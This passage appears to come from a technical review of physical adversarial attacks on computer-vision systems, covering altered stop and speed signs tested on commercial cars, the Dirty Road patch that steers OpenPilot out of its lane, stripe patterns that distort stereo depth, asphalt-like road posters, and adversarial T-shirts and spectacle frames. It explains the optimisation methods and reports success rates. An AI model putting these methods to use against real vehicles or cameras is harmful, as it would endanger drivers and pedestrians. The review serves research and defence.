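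| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 | 89.8% |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked on every drive in the other two. The attacks succeeded on 6 of 90 drives, or 6.67 per cent, while the transfer rates in the original papers averaged 51.6 per cent. The two averages measure different things, because the older figures describe the output of academic models over camera frames and the new one is a share of complete drives past a sign.

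An attack's success against academic models did not predict whether it would work on a commercial car. Jia's attack had by far the best transfer record and had once fooled a car, yet it failed on all four. Robust Physical Perturbations had the worst record, but one of its two designs hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three drives. Car 2 read the altered speed-limit signs without difficulty, so the weakness did not affect all of its sign recognition. Wang and colleagues could only guess why Car 2 missed the stop sign. For example, the manufacturer might have tuned stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms or might still be using an older model design. The researchers reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

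Three drives per combination is a small sample. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63 per cent, and three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 37 per cent. The researchers reply that results never varied within a combination and that every drive gives the software many chances to find the sign. Thirty drives per sign would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed completely in that time. The evidence is stronger for Cars 1, 3 and 4 taken together, which had no successes in 54 drives.

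The low speed is a more serious limit. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m before a sign at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slower approach gives the software far more opportunities to recognise the sign, which makes a hiding attack harder. The 6.67 per cent figure could therefore understate how well the same signs would work in ordinary traffic.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the estimate includes all the sales of five brands. The team tested only one model from each of four of those brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

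### Spatial memorization

In the tests, the displays did not show the camera's detections in real time. A newly detected speed limit appeared only once the car was halfway past the sign. In Car 2, a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed it, regardless of what the camera detected in the meantime.

Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of the same object across frames, typically keeps an object for at most 3 seconds after losing sight of it, so these three cars evidently stored the sign's type and location and cleared the record only when they reached that location. The researchers named this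 behaviour spatial memorization.

If a car remembers a sign after recognising it once, hiding attacks become harder and appearing attacks become easier. A hiding attack has to succeed every time the car could otherwise store the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once for the car to remember a sign that does not exist. A defence against hiding attacks therefore needs to work at only one of these moments during the approach, but a defence against appearing attacks has to work at all of them.

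The two successes against Car 2 therefore look more serious. That car needed at most one second to memorise a stop sign, so on each of three drives the altered sign must have stayed hidden for nearly all of the many-second approach.

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason why the other attacks failed, but their results only partly support this. Car 1 lacked spatial memorization and still displayed the stop sign on all 18 drives past altered signs, while the only car that any attack defeated did have it. Something else must explain the failures on Car 1, and the simplest explanation is that the attacks transferred poorly from the substitute models to the car's software.

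It is still unclear how a car's memory of signs would treat a misreading, such as McAfee's altered 35 sign being read as 85. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, the speed-limit display will show what the car reads in the last few metres.

### Success over a whole approach

Because of this memory, a share of camera frames says little about what the driver will see. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that estimate success over a complete approach from measurements on an ordinary model:

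$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hiding attack and SysAA that of an appearing attack. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *d* is the distance from which the model detects an unaltered sign, and *n* is the number of equal stretches into which the researchers divide it.
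- *f*<sub>HA</sub><sup>*i*</sup> and *f*<sub>AA</sub><sup>*i*</sup> are the shares of frames in stretch *i* in which the hiding or the appearing attack works.
- *v* is the speed of the car, and *t* is the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign.

The car covers *vt* metres in the time it needs to memorise a sign, so an approach contains *d/vt* opportunities to memorise it. Each of the *n* stretches contains an equal share of these opportunities, which gives the exponent. The first formula multiplies the success rates because a hiding attack has to work at every opportunity. The second multiplies the failure rates to find the chance that an appearing attack never works, then subtracts that from 1.

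Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9<sup>20</sup>) of working all 20 times. An appearing attack that works only 10 per cent of the time has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) of working at least once.

Successive frames in a real approach are correlated. They show the sign from almost the same angle in the same light, so a pattern that fools a model in one frame will probably fool it in the next. This correlation moves the success rate of both attacks towards the rate for a single frame. If all 20 moments had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed in 90 per cent of approaches and the appearing attack in 10 per cent.

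A second difference from the simple example is that an attack's strength changes with distance, which can work against the hiding attack if failures collect in one stretch of road. If a pattern always works at 18 of the 20 moments and never at the other two, its average is still 90 per cent, but it never hides the sign for a whole approach. The two formulas allow for this by treating each stretch separately, but they still assume that the opportunities are independent.

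The researchers reprinted the three hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorization times of up to one second. The transfer columns show averages over six models that were not used to compute the attacks.

| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Attacked model, frames | Attacked model, whole approach | Transfer, frames | Transfer, whole approach |
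|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even with full knowledge of the model, two of the attacks would rarely hide a sign for a whole approach. Robust Physical Perturbations worked in every frame at 25 to 30 m but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 m, and the failures at close range account for much of the drop. Measured over a whole approach, the attack even did better when transferred to other models than against the model it was computed for.

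These estimates depend heavily on *t*. The cars memorised a sign after seeing it for one second, but nobody tested shorter times. For Robust Physical Perturbations at 30 mph, the formula gives about 15 per cent if a car needs one second and about 2 per cent if it needs half a second.

The correction goes the other way for appearing attacks. *Seeing isn't Believing* tested a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and per frame the hiding attack was about three times as successful against the model it was made for. Over a whole approach, however, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time and the hiding attack 45.1 per cent. When transferred to other models, the rates were 64.2 and 12.4 per cent. The paper also nested a short-range pattern inside a long-range one, which raised the per-frame success rate of another appearing attack by 22 percentage points but its estimated success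 over an approach only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

### Appearing attacks on production cars

Wang's drives included only hiding attacks, so they could not confirm the prediction that appearing attacks would work better on real products. Two other studies provide evidence on this, both using text-to-image diffusion models, which generate pictures from a written description.

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, printed pictures generated by diffusion models and showed each one once to a Tesla Model 3, which detected 73 per cent of them as stop signs. How people see the pictures matters too, because one that would also fool a driver is simply a forged sign. In another team's later survey about pictures made by this method, 68 per cent of people saw a real stop sign in the versions that included the word "STOP", and 26 per cent in those without it.

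That survey is part of the most extensive recent test on production cars, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, guides the picture generator with an objective that rewards pictures a detector accepts as the chosen sign and penalises features by which people would recognise that sign. The resulting pictures resemble graffiti or advertising.

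The method exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise stop signs. The researchers generated pictures of stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to 100 people and a detector. When the lettering was missing, people answered "stop sign" only 19 per cent of the time, but the detector still accepted 82 per cent of the pictures. It accepted 62 per cent of those without the octagonal shape. People evidently rely mostly on the word, and the detector relies more on shape and colour.

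Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign on cars from two leading, unnamed brands. One car could not recognise stop signs, so they used a 5 km/h speed limit sign and, on another car, a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each picture ten times, placing it either directly ahead or at the side of the road, while a passenger watched the displays. They knew of spatial memorization from Wang's work, so after each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The false sign appeared on the display in 97 per cent of drives.

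This is far above the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks, as expected from the formulas. But the two studies used different attacks, signs and cars, so the difference cannot be attributed to memory alone. The conditions were also favourable, since all the drives took place on a sunny afternoon. The pictures were sometimes conspicuous. Of 121 people surveyed, 21 per cent thought they saw a real sign, and only 41 per cent thought the picture was likely to occur in daily life.

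Ma and colleagues used a driving simulator to test whether a misread sign would also change how a vehicle drives. The simulated vehicle stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with three older attacks. The detector recognised the DiffSign picture from much farther away, which left the vehicle time to react. On the production cars the team recorded only the display, so McAfee's test is the only one in this group in which a misread sign changed a real car's speed.

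*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) reports attacks on road signs with fluorescent ink. A Tesla Model Y drove past the altered signs, but it only carried a dashboard camera, and a separate computer ran academic models on the video. The experiment therefore did not test the Tesla's own sign recognition. The results also may not carry over to sunlight. The hiding attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 92 per cent of frames at 200 lux, roughly the level of a lit room, but in only 31 per cent at 3,000 lux. Wang and colleagues had measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their sunny roof.

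Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, made patches that transfer better between open models. They computed one patch against two detectors together and tested it on a third, SSD. On a standard collection of photographs, SSD's mean average precision, a common score for detection accuracy, was 32 with this patch and 52 with a blank white one. They also ran tests on simulator images and with printed patches in real scenes, but did not test the recognition system of a car on sale. Given the results of Jia's attack, good transfer among open detectors is weak evidence about how a patch will perform on cars on sale.

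Newer driving software may not have a separate sign-recognition step to attack. An end-to-end planner is a single model that turns sensor data directly into a path for the car. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches, though not altered signs, against several such planners on recorded drives. One planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3 per cent of its driving score when the researchers applied the same general-purpose patch to all the recordings. They warn against calling it robust, because digital attacks not limited to a patch degraded it substantially. Planners that also process language might respond to a command written on a sign, which an attacker could make without computing a pattern.

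### Hostile use on public roads

None of these studies describes a confirmed case of someone using an altered sign to attack a car's recognition system on a public road. McAfee called its work "highly academic" at the time. Steve Povolny, who headed the research group, told Dark Reading that the group wasn't claiming attackers were likely to force cars off the road (*Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*).

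The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. The studies were experiments and did not search accident records. A driver who saw a wrong speed limit on the dashboard would probably blame the car, and an investigator would have to find the sign before anyone cleaned or replaced it. Even then, a strip of tape on the sign could be ordinary vandalism, with no intent to fool a car.

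## Printed patterns that mislead steering and distance estimates

An altered sign works by making a driving system misclassify it. Printed patterns can also shift the system's estimates of quantities, such as where the lane runs and how far away an obstacle is. Even a modest error matters if the vehicle acts on it many times a second.

### Stickers at an intersection

Automated lane centring steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab tried to mislead this function in a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes their two approaches.

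The team first tried to hide a real lane line from the car. Patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest version that worked was conspicuous enough to alert a driver. The researchers concluded that the lane recognition was robust and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

The team then tried to exploit the system's tolerance for worn and broken lines, which might also make it accept a few marks that are not a line at all. They put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where there were no lane lines. The car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and steered into the oncoming lane on the far side. The white paper does not report the number of runs, so the test shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

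Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply alongside its own summary. Tesla called the demonstration "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override the system with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to do so. The security updates Tesla mentioned addressed a separate finding, that the steering could be controlled remotely. Tesla announced no change to lane recognition. The Register (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised the lab's work.

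### The Dirty Road patch

Tesla's answer relies on the driver reacting in time. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (USENIX Security 2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) counted an attack as successful only if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a driver reaction time they took from a California handbook for commercial drivers. They also studied attacks on roads with ordinary lane lines, where lane centring is supposed to operate.

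The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam. A neural network finds the lane lines in each camera image, and the software plans a path midway between them. A controller then calculates the steering angle needed to follow that path, and the car turns the wheel toward that angle, up to a fixed limit.

The attack used a large printed sheet that looked like an asphalt repair with pale stains. The researchers used only shades of grey, kept the stains darker than the lane lines and redrew any line that the sheet covered, so people would still see the true lane. They assumed a white-box attacker who also had a recording of the target road.

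A single misread image barely moves the car. OpenPilot's controller ran 100 times a second and could change the steering angle by at most 0.25° each time. It ran five times between camera images, so even an extreme command could change the steering angle by only 1.25° before the next image arrived. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph (72 km/h) this shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm.

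If the error persists and the wheel keeps turning at a steady rate, the car's sideways shift grows roughly with the cube of time, because the steering angle grows in proportion to time and the change of heading with the square of time. By this simplified estimate, a shift of 0.3 mm after one frame becomes 0.3 m after ten frames, or half a second. The pattern therefore has to mislead the network in the same direction for many consecutive frames.

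Expectation over transformation is poorly suited to this task because it averages over views chosen independently of the pattern. On the road, the pattern itself affects the views. If it makes the lane seem to bend left, the car steers left, and the next image shows the road from farther left and at a new angle. The researchers therefore simulated a drive inside the computation:

1. The program inserts the current patch into the first image of a recorded drive and runs OpenPilot on it.
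2. A motion model, which predicts a car's path from its speed and steering, calculates where OpenPilot's command would take the car.
3. The program shifts and turns the next recorded image to show the road from that position, with the patch still in the same place on the ground, and runs OpenPilot again.
4. After the last image, the program calculates how changes to the patch would bend the planned path across all the images. It adjusts the patch and starts another simulated drive.

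The last step needs a quantity that the program can differentiate. The steering angle is unsuitable because the controller's calculations are generally not differentiable, so Sato and colleagues used the slope of the planned path:

$$\text{bend} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \; \sum_{d \in D_t} \nabla \rho_t(d)$$

For each image *t* of the *T* images in the drive, *ρ<sub>t</sub>* is the path that OpenPilot plans, *D<sub>t</sub>* is a set of points along it, and ∇*ρ<sub>t</sub>*(*d*) is the slope at point *d*. Raising or lowering the sum bends the path in opposite directions. Each path depends on earlier images as well as the current one, because the network retains information from them. Another term in the objective limits how bright the stains become.

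### Success on recorded roads

The team computed patches for 40 ten-second recordings from California, half on highways and half on local roads. They tested one attack to the left and one to the right on each recording, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if it moved the car 0.735 m from its normal path on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road, roughly the gap between the side of a car and the lane line. The attack succeeded in 97.5 per cent of scenarios with the faintest stains and in all of them with two stronger versions. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, but this average includes local roads, where the required deviation was less than half that on highways.

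To test whether simulating the drive was worth the extra work, the researchers compared their patch with two simpler designs: a pattern computed for a single frame with expectation over transformation, and a straight white line, which was a stronger version of Tencent's stickers.

| Length of the altered area | Dirty Road patch | Single-frame pattern | Drawn white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 53 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
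| 18 m | 66 of 80 | 7 of 80 | 11 of 80 |
| 36 m | 80 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 43 of 80 |

The simulated drive helped most when the patch was short. The poor result for the white line suggests that Tencent's stickers, which spanned less than 5 m, worked because there was no real line nearby to conflict with them.

These tests favour the attack because the researchers used the same motion model to compute it and to produce the test drives. To check the effect of this, they disturbed the car's position at every control step, and the attack still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time with an average shift of 1 m. They also tested three OpenPilot lane models of different designs. The attack succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time against the model it was computed for, and an average of 63 per cent of the time against the others. The team could not test any other manufacturer's system.

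### A paper road, a simulator and a real car

The physical evidence comes from three experiments. In the first, the team printed a road and a patch on paper at a scale of 1:12 and pointed OpenPilot's own dashcam at them. The team had calculated that the patch would produce a steering command of 23.4° to the left, and the system produced 24.5°. Without the patch, it steered 0.9° to the right. The command stayed between 20° and 24° to the left under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux. The brightest condition matches a cloudy midday and is about a twentieth of the light measured on the sunny car park roof where researchers tested altered signs on commercial cars. The camera stood still, so the experiment tested single images rather than a drive.

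The second experiment ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator with a patch 70 m long. From each of 18 starting positions, the simulated car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all ten runs.

In the third test, the researchers drove a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 mph (45 km/h) on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The road had no patch, so the team fed the lane errors recorded in the simulator directly into OpenPilot. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with these errors and in none of the ten without. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. Sato and colleagues attribute this to a cautious setting meant to prevent false alarms. The boxes may also have contributed, since cardboard reflects radar much more weakly than a metal vehicle does.

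The tests cover each step from printing the patch to the collision, but no car drove over a printed patch. The researchers explain that OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph and that they had no access to a private test track.

The researchers also tried five defences that alter the camera image before the network receives it, for example by compressing or blurring it. With the defences weak enough to keep normal driving safe, the attack still succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. Comparing the detected lane with a detailed stored map could expose the false bend, but such maps contain errors, and driver-assistance systems of the time generally did not use them. The main lane model attacked dates from December 2019, so the success rates are weak evidence about current software. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*,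 still use the Dirty Road patch as their example of an attack on lane centring.

### Repeated stripes and stereo cameras

A pattern can also distort the estimated distance to an obstacle. A stereo camera consists of two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two images, while a distant one appears at almost the same position. This difference in pixels is the disparity, and the distance follows from

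$$Z = \frac{f \times B}{d}$$

where *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *B* the baseline (the distance between the two cameras) and *d* the disparity.

To find the disparity, the software takes a small area in the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. Regular stripes give it several equally good matches. Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, express the problem as

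$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

where *C* is the mismatch between pixel *x* in the left image and the pixel *d* places away in the right one, *s* is the width of one repeat of the pattern in pixels, and *n* is any whole number. The software looks for the smallest mismatch, but on stripes the correct disparity and those one or two repeats away have nearly the same value.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 m as common in automated driving. With these values, an obstacle 10 m away has a disparity of 30 pixels, and stripes spaced 10 cm apart on it would repeat every 10 pixels in the image.

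| Match | Disparity | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| One repeat too low | 20 pixels | 15 m |
| Correct | 30 pixels | 10 m |
| One repeat too high | 40 pixels | 7.5 m |

The ambiguity remains as the camera gets closer. Moving from 10 m to 5 m doubles both the disparity and the width of the stripes in the image, so the wrong matches give distances of 7.5 m and 3.75 m. The proportional error stays the same as long as the camera can resolve the stripes.

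Repeating visual patterns can make both conventional matching algorithms and neural networks misjudge distance, according to the University of Florida's September 2026 press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. A team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and models. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An automated vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

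The team will present its paper at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026. The release gives no success rates, distances or speeds, and does not make clear whether the test vehicle braked. The driving test used a pattern of projected light, so it provides no evidence about a printed version.

It is uncertain how much pattern an attacker needs. According to the University of Florida release, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but Xing's team had found that simply repeating a texture works badly on a patch. In one example from *DepthVanish*, the model estimated the distance to such a patch as 7.1 m, when it was actually 7 m. The surroundings of a small patch probably help the software choose the right match. Regular gaps between the repeated parts made the patch far more effective, and this design also misled the Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. In *Cheating Stereo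 Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) used a renderer that reproduces both cameras' views to compute patterns that blend an object into its background.

Rampazzi's group proposes treating the cause of the ambiguity instead of training models on more examples of stripes. For conventional algorithms, they wrote a software change that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. They tested both changes in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site, but the release does not report how many errors remained or whether accuracy suffered elsewhere.

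Systems that estimate distance with a single camera have no disparity to measure, so a network has to infer distance from the content of the picture. Zheng (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, argues that flat patches against such networks work only over a limited range of angles and distances, and covers the whole vehicle with a pattern instead.

### Road posters that create obstacles

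Camera-based 3D detectors identify objects and estimate their position, size and heading in space. An appearing attack can make such a detector falsely detect a vehicle on an empty stretch of road.

In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), Wang, He and colleagues used 2 by 4 m posters, laid flat on the road, to make a detector report a vehicle that wasn't there. An earlier poster had been effective but garish, so they designed theirs to resemble asphalt. They trained an image generator on more than 2,000 drone photographs of road surfaces and rewarded it for images that fooled the detector. They then searched the generator's possible outputs for the one that worked best in a particular scene.

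Researchers inserted posters into recorded images, 7 to 10 m ahead of or behind the car, and made 2,000 attempts against each of six detectors. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre. The success rate ranged from 37.3 to 62.6 per cent. Without a poster, the detectors reported an object at the same places at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

The team used lenient criteria, accepting detections with a confidence of only 0.1. When it required the false object to be within 0.5 m of the centre, the success rates fell to between 8.2 and 28.8 per cent. The best result also relied on fitting the poster to the scene; posters straight from the generator succeeded against the same detector in 23.4 per cent of attempts. On one of the six detectors, an ordinary picture of a vehicle did almost as well as the computed poster (45.1 against 49.1 per cent).

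For the physical test, the researchers built a camera platform, trained a detector for it and printed a poster on banner fabric. They give the results as shares of attempts, most likely camera frames:

| Condition | False vehicle detected |
|---|---|
| In the sun | 170 of 344 (49.4%) |
| In the shade | 78 of 276 (28.3%) |
| Wrinkled poster | 103 of 256 (40.2%) |
| Partly covered poster | 92 of 210 (43.8%) |
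| Indoors | 57 of 292 (19.5%) |

Distance severely limits these posters. A camera near the ground views the road at a shallow angle, which compresses anything lying on it in the image. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 4 m long poster takes up about 78 rows of the image when its near edge is 7 m away, but only about 7 rows at 27 m. On a second set of recordings, the attack worked best at 9 to 10 m and weakened beyond that. A car at 50 km/h goes from 10 m away to 7 m in about 0.2 seconds, or roughly four frames at 20 frames a second. Wang, He and colleagues note that a driving system is likely to dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames. Their tests measured the detector's output, so the effect on a vehicle's brakes remains unknown.

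The earlier poster fooled two detectors in 91 and 82.6 per cent of attempts, but the rate fell below 2 per cent after the team added the poster to the training data and retrained the detectors. The asphalt-like posters still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time after the same kind of retraining, probably because the generator can produce many different ones.

### Size, wear and the driver

The shallow viewing angle also explains why the Dirty Road patch is so large. It was 5.4 m wide, wider than a standard 3.6 m highway lane, and 24 to 36 m long in the main tests. Anyone installing it would have to work in the roadway. Splitting the patch into eight smaller pieces still gave a success rate of 93.8 per cent in the recorded scenarios, but Sato and colleagues estimated the time needed to lay the pieces from videos of ordinary repair patches.

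Traffic would then drive over the print. The team tested the effects of lighting, printer colour and the camera, but not those of tyres, rain or dirt. The wrinkled and partly covered road posters kept most of their effect, but they were freshly printed.

Whether drivers would intervene depends partly on what they notice beforehand. In a study with 100 participants, Sato and colleagues found that fewer than 25 per cent would take over before the patch took effect, even with the most visible stains. The others would have less than a second on average once the car began to drift. The 2.5-second reaction time may be too long for a driver who has both hands on the wheel and feels it turn, but the study did not test anyone in a moving car. A false obstacle may instead make the car brake hard on a clear road and, as Rampazzi warns, endanger the vehicles behind it.

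## Printed patches worn by people

An attacker can photograph the scene around a fixed object, such as a sign or a road, and compute a pattern to suit it. A pattern worn by a person has to work in almost any scene, because the attacker can't photograph in advance every background the wearer will pass. The first such universal patch was a sticker that caused image classifiers to output the label "toaster".

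### One sticker for many scenes

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed the sticker by extending expectation over transformation:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\, t \sim T,\, l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

*A* turns and scales the patch *p* by a random transformation *t* and pastes it into photograph *x* at a random location *l*. *ŷ* is the class the attacker wants. The average now covers many unrelated photographs and positions as well as transformations. A pattern that needs a particular background scores badly on this average, so the computation tends to produce a pattern that causes the answer "toaster" by itself.

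Brown and colleagues think this works because a training photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the classifier learns to pick out the most salient item. The patch is more salient to the classifier than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, fooled the classifiers far less often, which supports this explanation.

In the physical demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99 per cent confidence.

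Brown and colleagues tested each patch size on 400 photographs and found that a patch had to be fairly large to work reliably against an unfamiliar model in any scene. An attacker who knows the exact image and accepts any wrong answer can change much less of it, and they cite a case where changing one pixel in 1,024 was often enough. They also tried the printed patch on a commercial image-recognition app, but it fooled the app only when it filled a significant part of the picture. They had not restricted the patch to printable colours, which may have weakened it.

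Brown's team expected that a detector would report a toaster and still find everything else in the image, so hiding a person requires a different objective. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes an early digital example by Liu and colleagues, a patch that made the detector YOLO miss objects anywhere in the image. The patch cut YOLO's mean average precision from 65.7 to 0.02 per cent.

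### From a cardboard square to a T-shirt

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a 40 cm square patch for a person to hold in front of the body. People are a harder target than stop signs because their clothes, poses and sizes vary more. The researchers pasted the patch onto many photographs of pedestrians and adjusted it to lower the YOLOv2 detector's scores.

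YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, the probability that it contains any object, and a separate score for each class. Lowering only the "person" score tended to make the detector report something else. One patch, computed to lower both scores, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Lowering objectness alone worked best. In the digital test, the detector still found 26 per cent of the people it had found in the untouched photographs, compared with 87 per cent when they carried a square of random noise.

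The printed board also hid people on video, but Thys and colleagues reported no success rate for it. The board had to be in the right position on the body, and the patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. The team suggested that simulating clothing might make it possible to print the pattern on a T-shirt.

Cloth is harder to work with than card. When a flat board turns or moves away, the whole pattern changes in a regular way that a few simulated rotations and scalings can cover. A shirt folds as its wearer moves, so neighbouring parts of the pattern stretch, tilt or disappear independently. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added this folding to the computation. They filmed people in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, tracked how its corners moved between frames, and fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for smooth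 bending:

$$\Delta(\mathbf{p}) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U\big(\lVert \hat{\mathbf{p}}_i - \mathbf{p} \rVert\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

Δ is the distance that a point **p**, with coordinates *φ* and *ψ*, moves in one direction. A second copy of the formula gives the distance in the other direction. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the pattern as if it were a flat sheet. Each term in the sum adds a bend around one checkerboard corner, **p̂**<sub>*i*</sub>, and *c<sub>i</sub>* sets its strength. The program fits the numbers *a* and *c* so that the simulated corners move as the real ones did. It then averages the attack over many such folds.

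The researchers compared this design with one that left out the folds and with the pattern from Thys's board, which they recomputed using their own videos. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found a person nearby in ordinary clothes.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
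| Board pattern | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Computed without folds | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Computed with folds | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Modelling the shirt's folds raised the success rate in filmed tests by about 20 percentage points against both detectors, but it was still 14 to 17 points lower than in digital tests. Even with the best shirt, YOLOv2 detected the wearer in 43 per cent of frames, probably often enough to trigger a system that raises an alarm after a few detections.

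The shirt worked well up to about 4 m away and 20 degrees off straight-on. At 30 degrees part of the pattern was hidden and success dropped sharply, and beyond 7 m the camera could not resolve the pattern. Sitting down creased and covered the pattern, reducing the success rate to 32 per cent. Busy backgrounds reduced success less. A shirt designed to fool one of the two detectors hid its wearer from the other in only 10 to 13 per cent of digital frames.

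### Spectacle frames and face recognition

Someone attacking a face recognition system may want to avoid being recognised (dodging) or to be recognised as a particular other person (impersonation). In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) pursued both goals with patterned paper glued to the front of ordinary spectacle frames. They also introduced the non-printability score later used in attacks on stop signs.

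The two goals lead to different objectives for the pattern *r*:

$$\text{dodging: } \arg\min_{r} \sum_{x \in X} -L\big(f(x+r), c_{\text{wearer}}\big) \qquad \text{impersonation: } \arg\min_{r} \sum_{x \in X} L\big(f(x+r), c_{\text{target}}\big)$$

*X* is a set of photographs of the wearer, *f* is the recognition network, and *L* is small when the network's output favours the person *c* and large otherwise. Dodging can move the output away from the wearer in any direction, while impersonation has to move it towards one particular person. Both versions also penalise unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

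The researchers chose spectacles because subtler changes would be lost in printing. When they altered the whole face digitally, an average change of 1.7 colour levels per pixel was enough to fool the network, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in white-box attacks on two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The percentages are shares of the photographs taken in each session, and the last column counts only impersonations above a confidence threshold.

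| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
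| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

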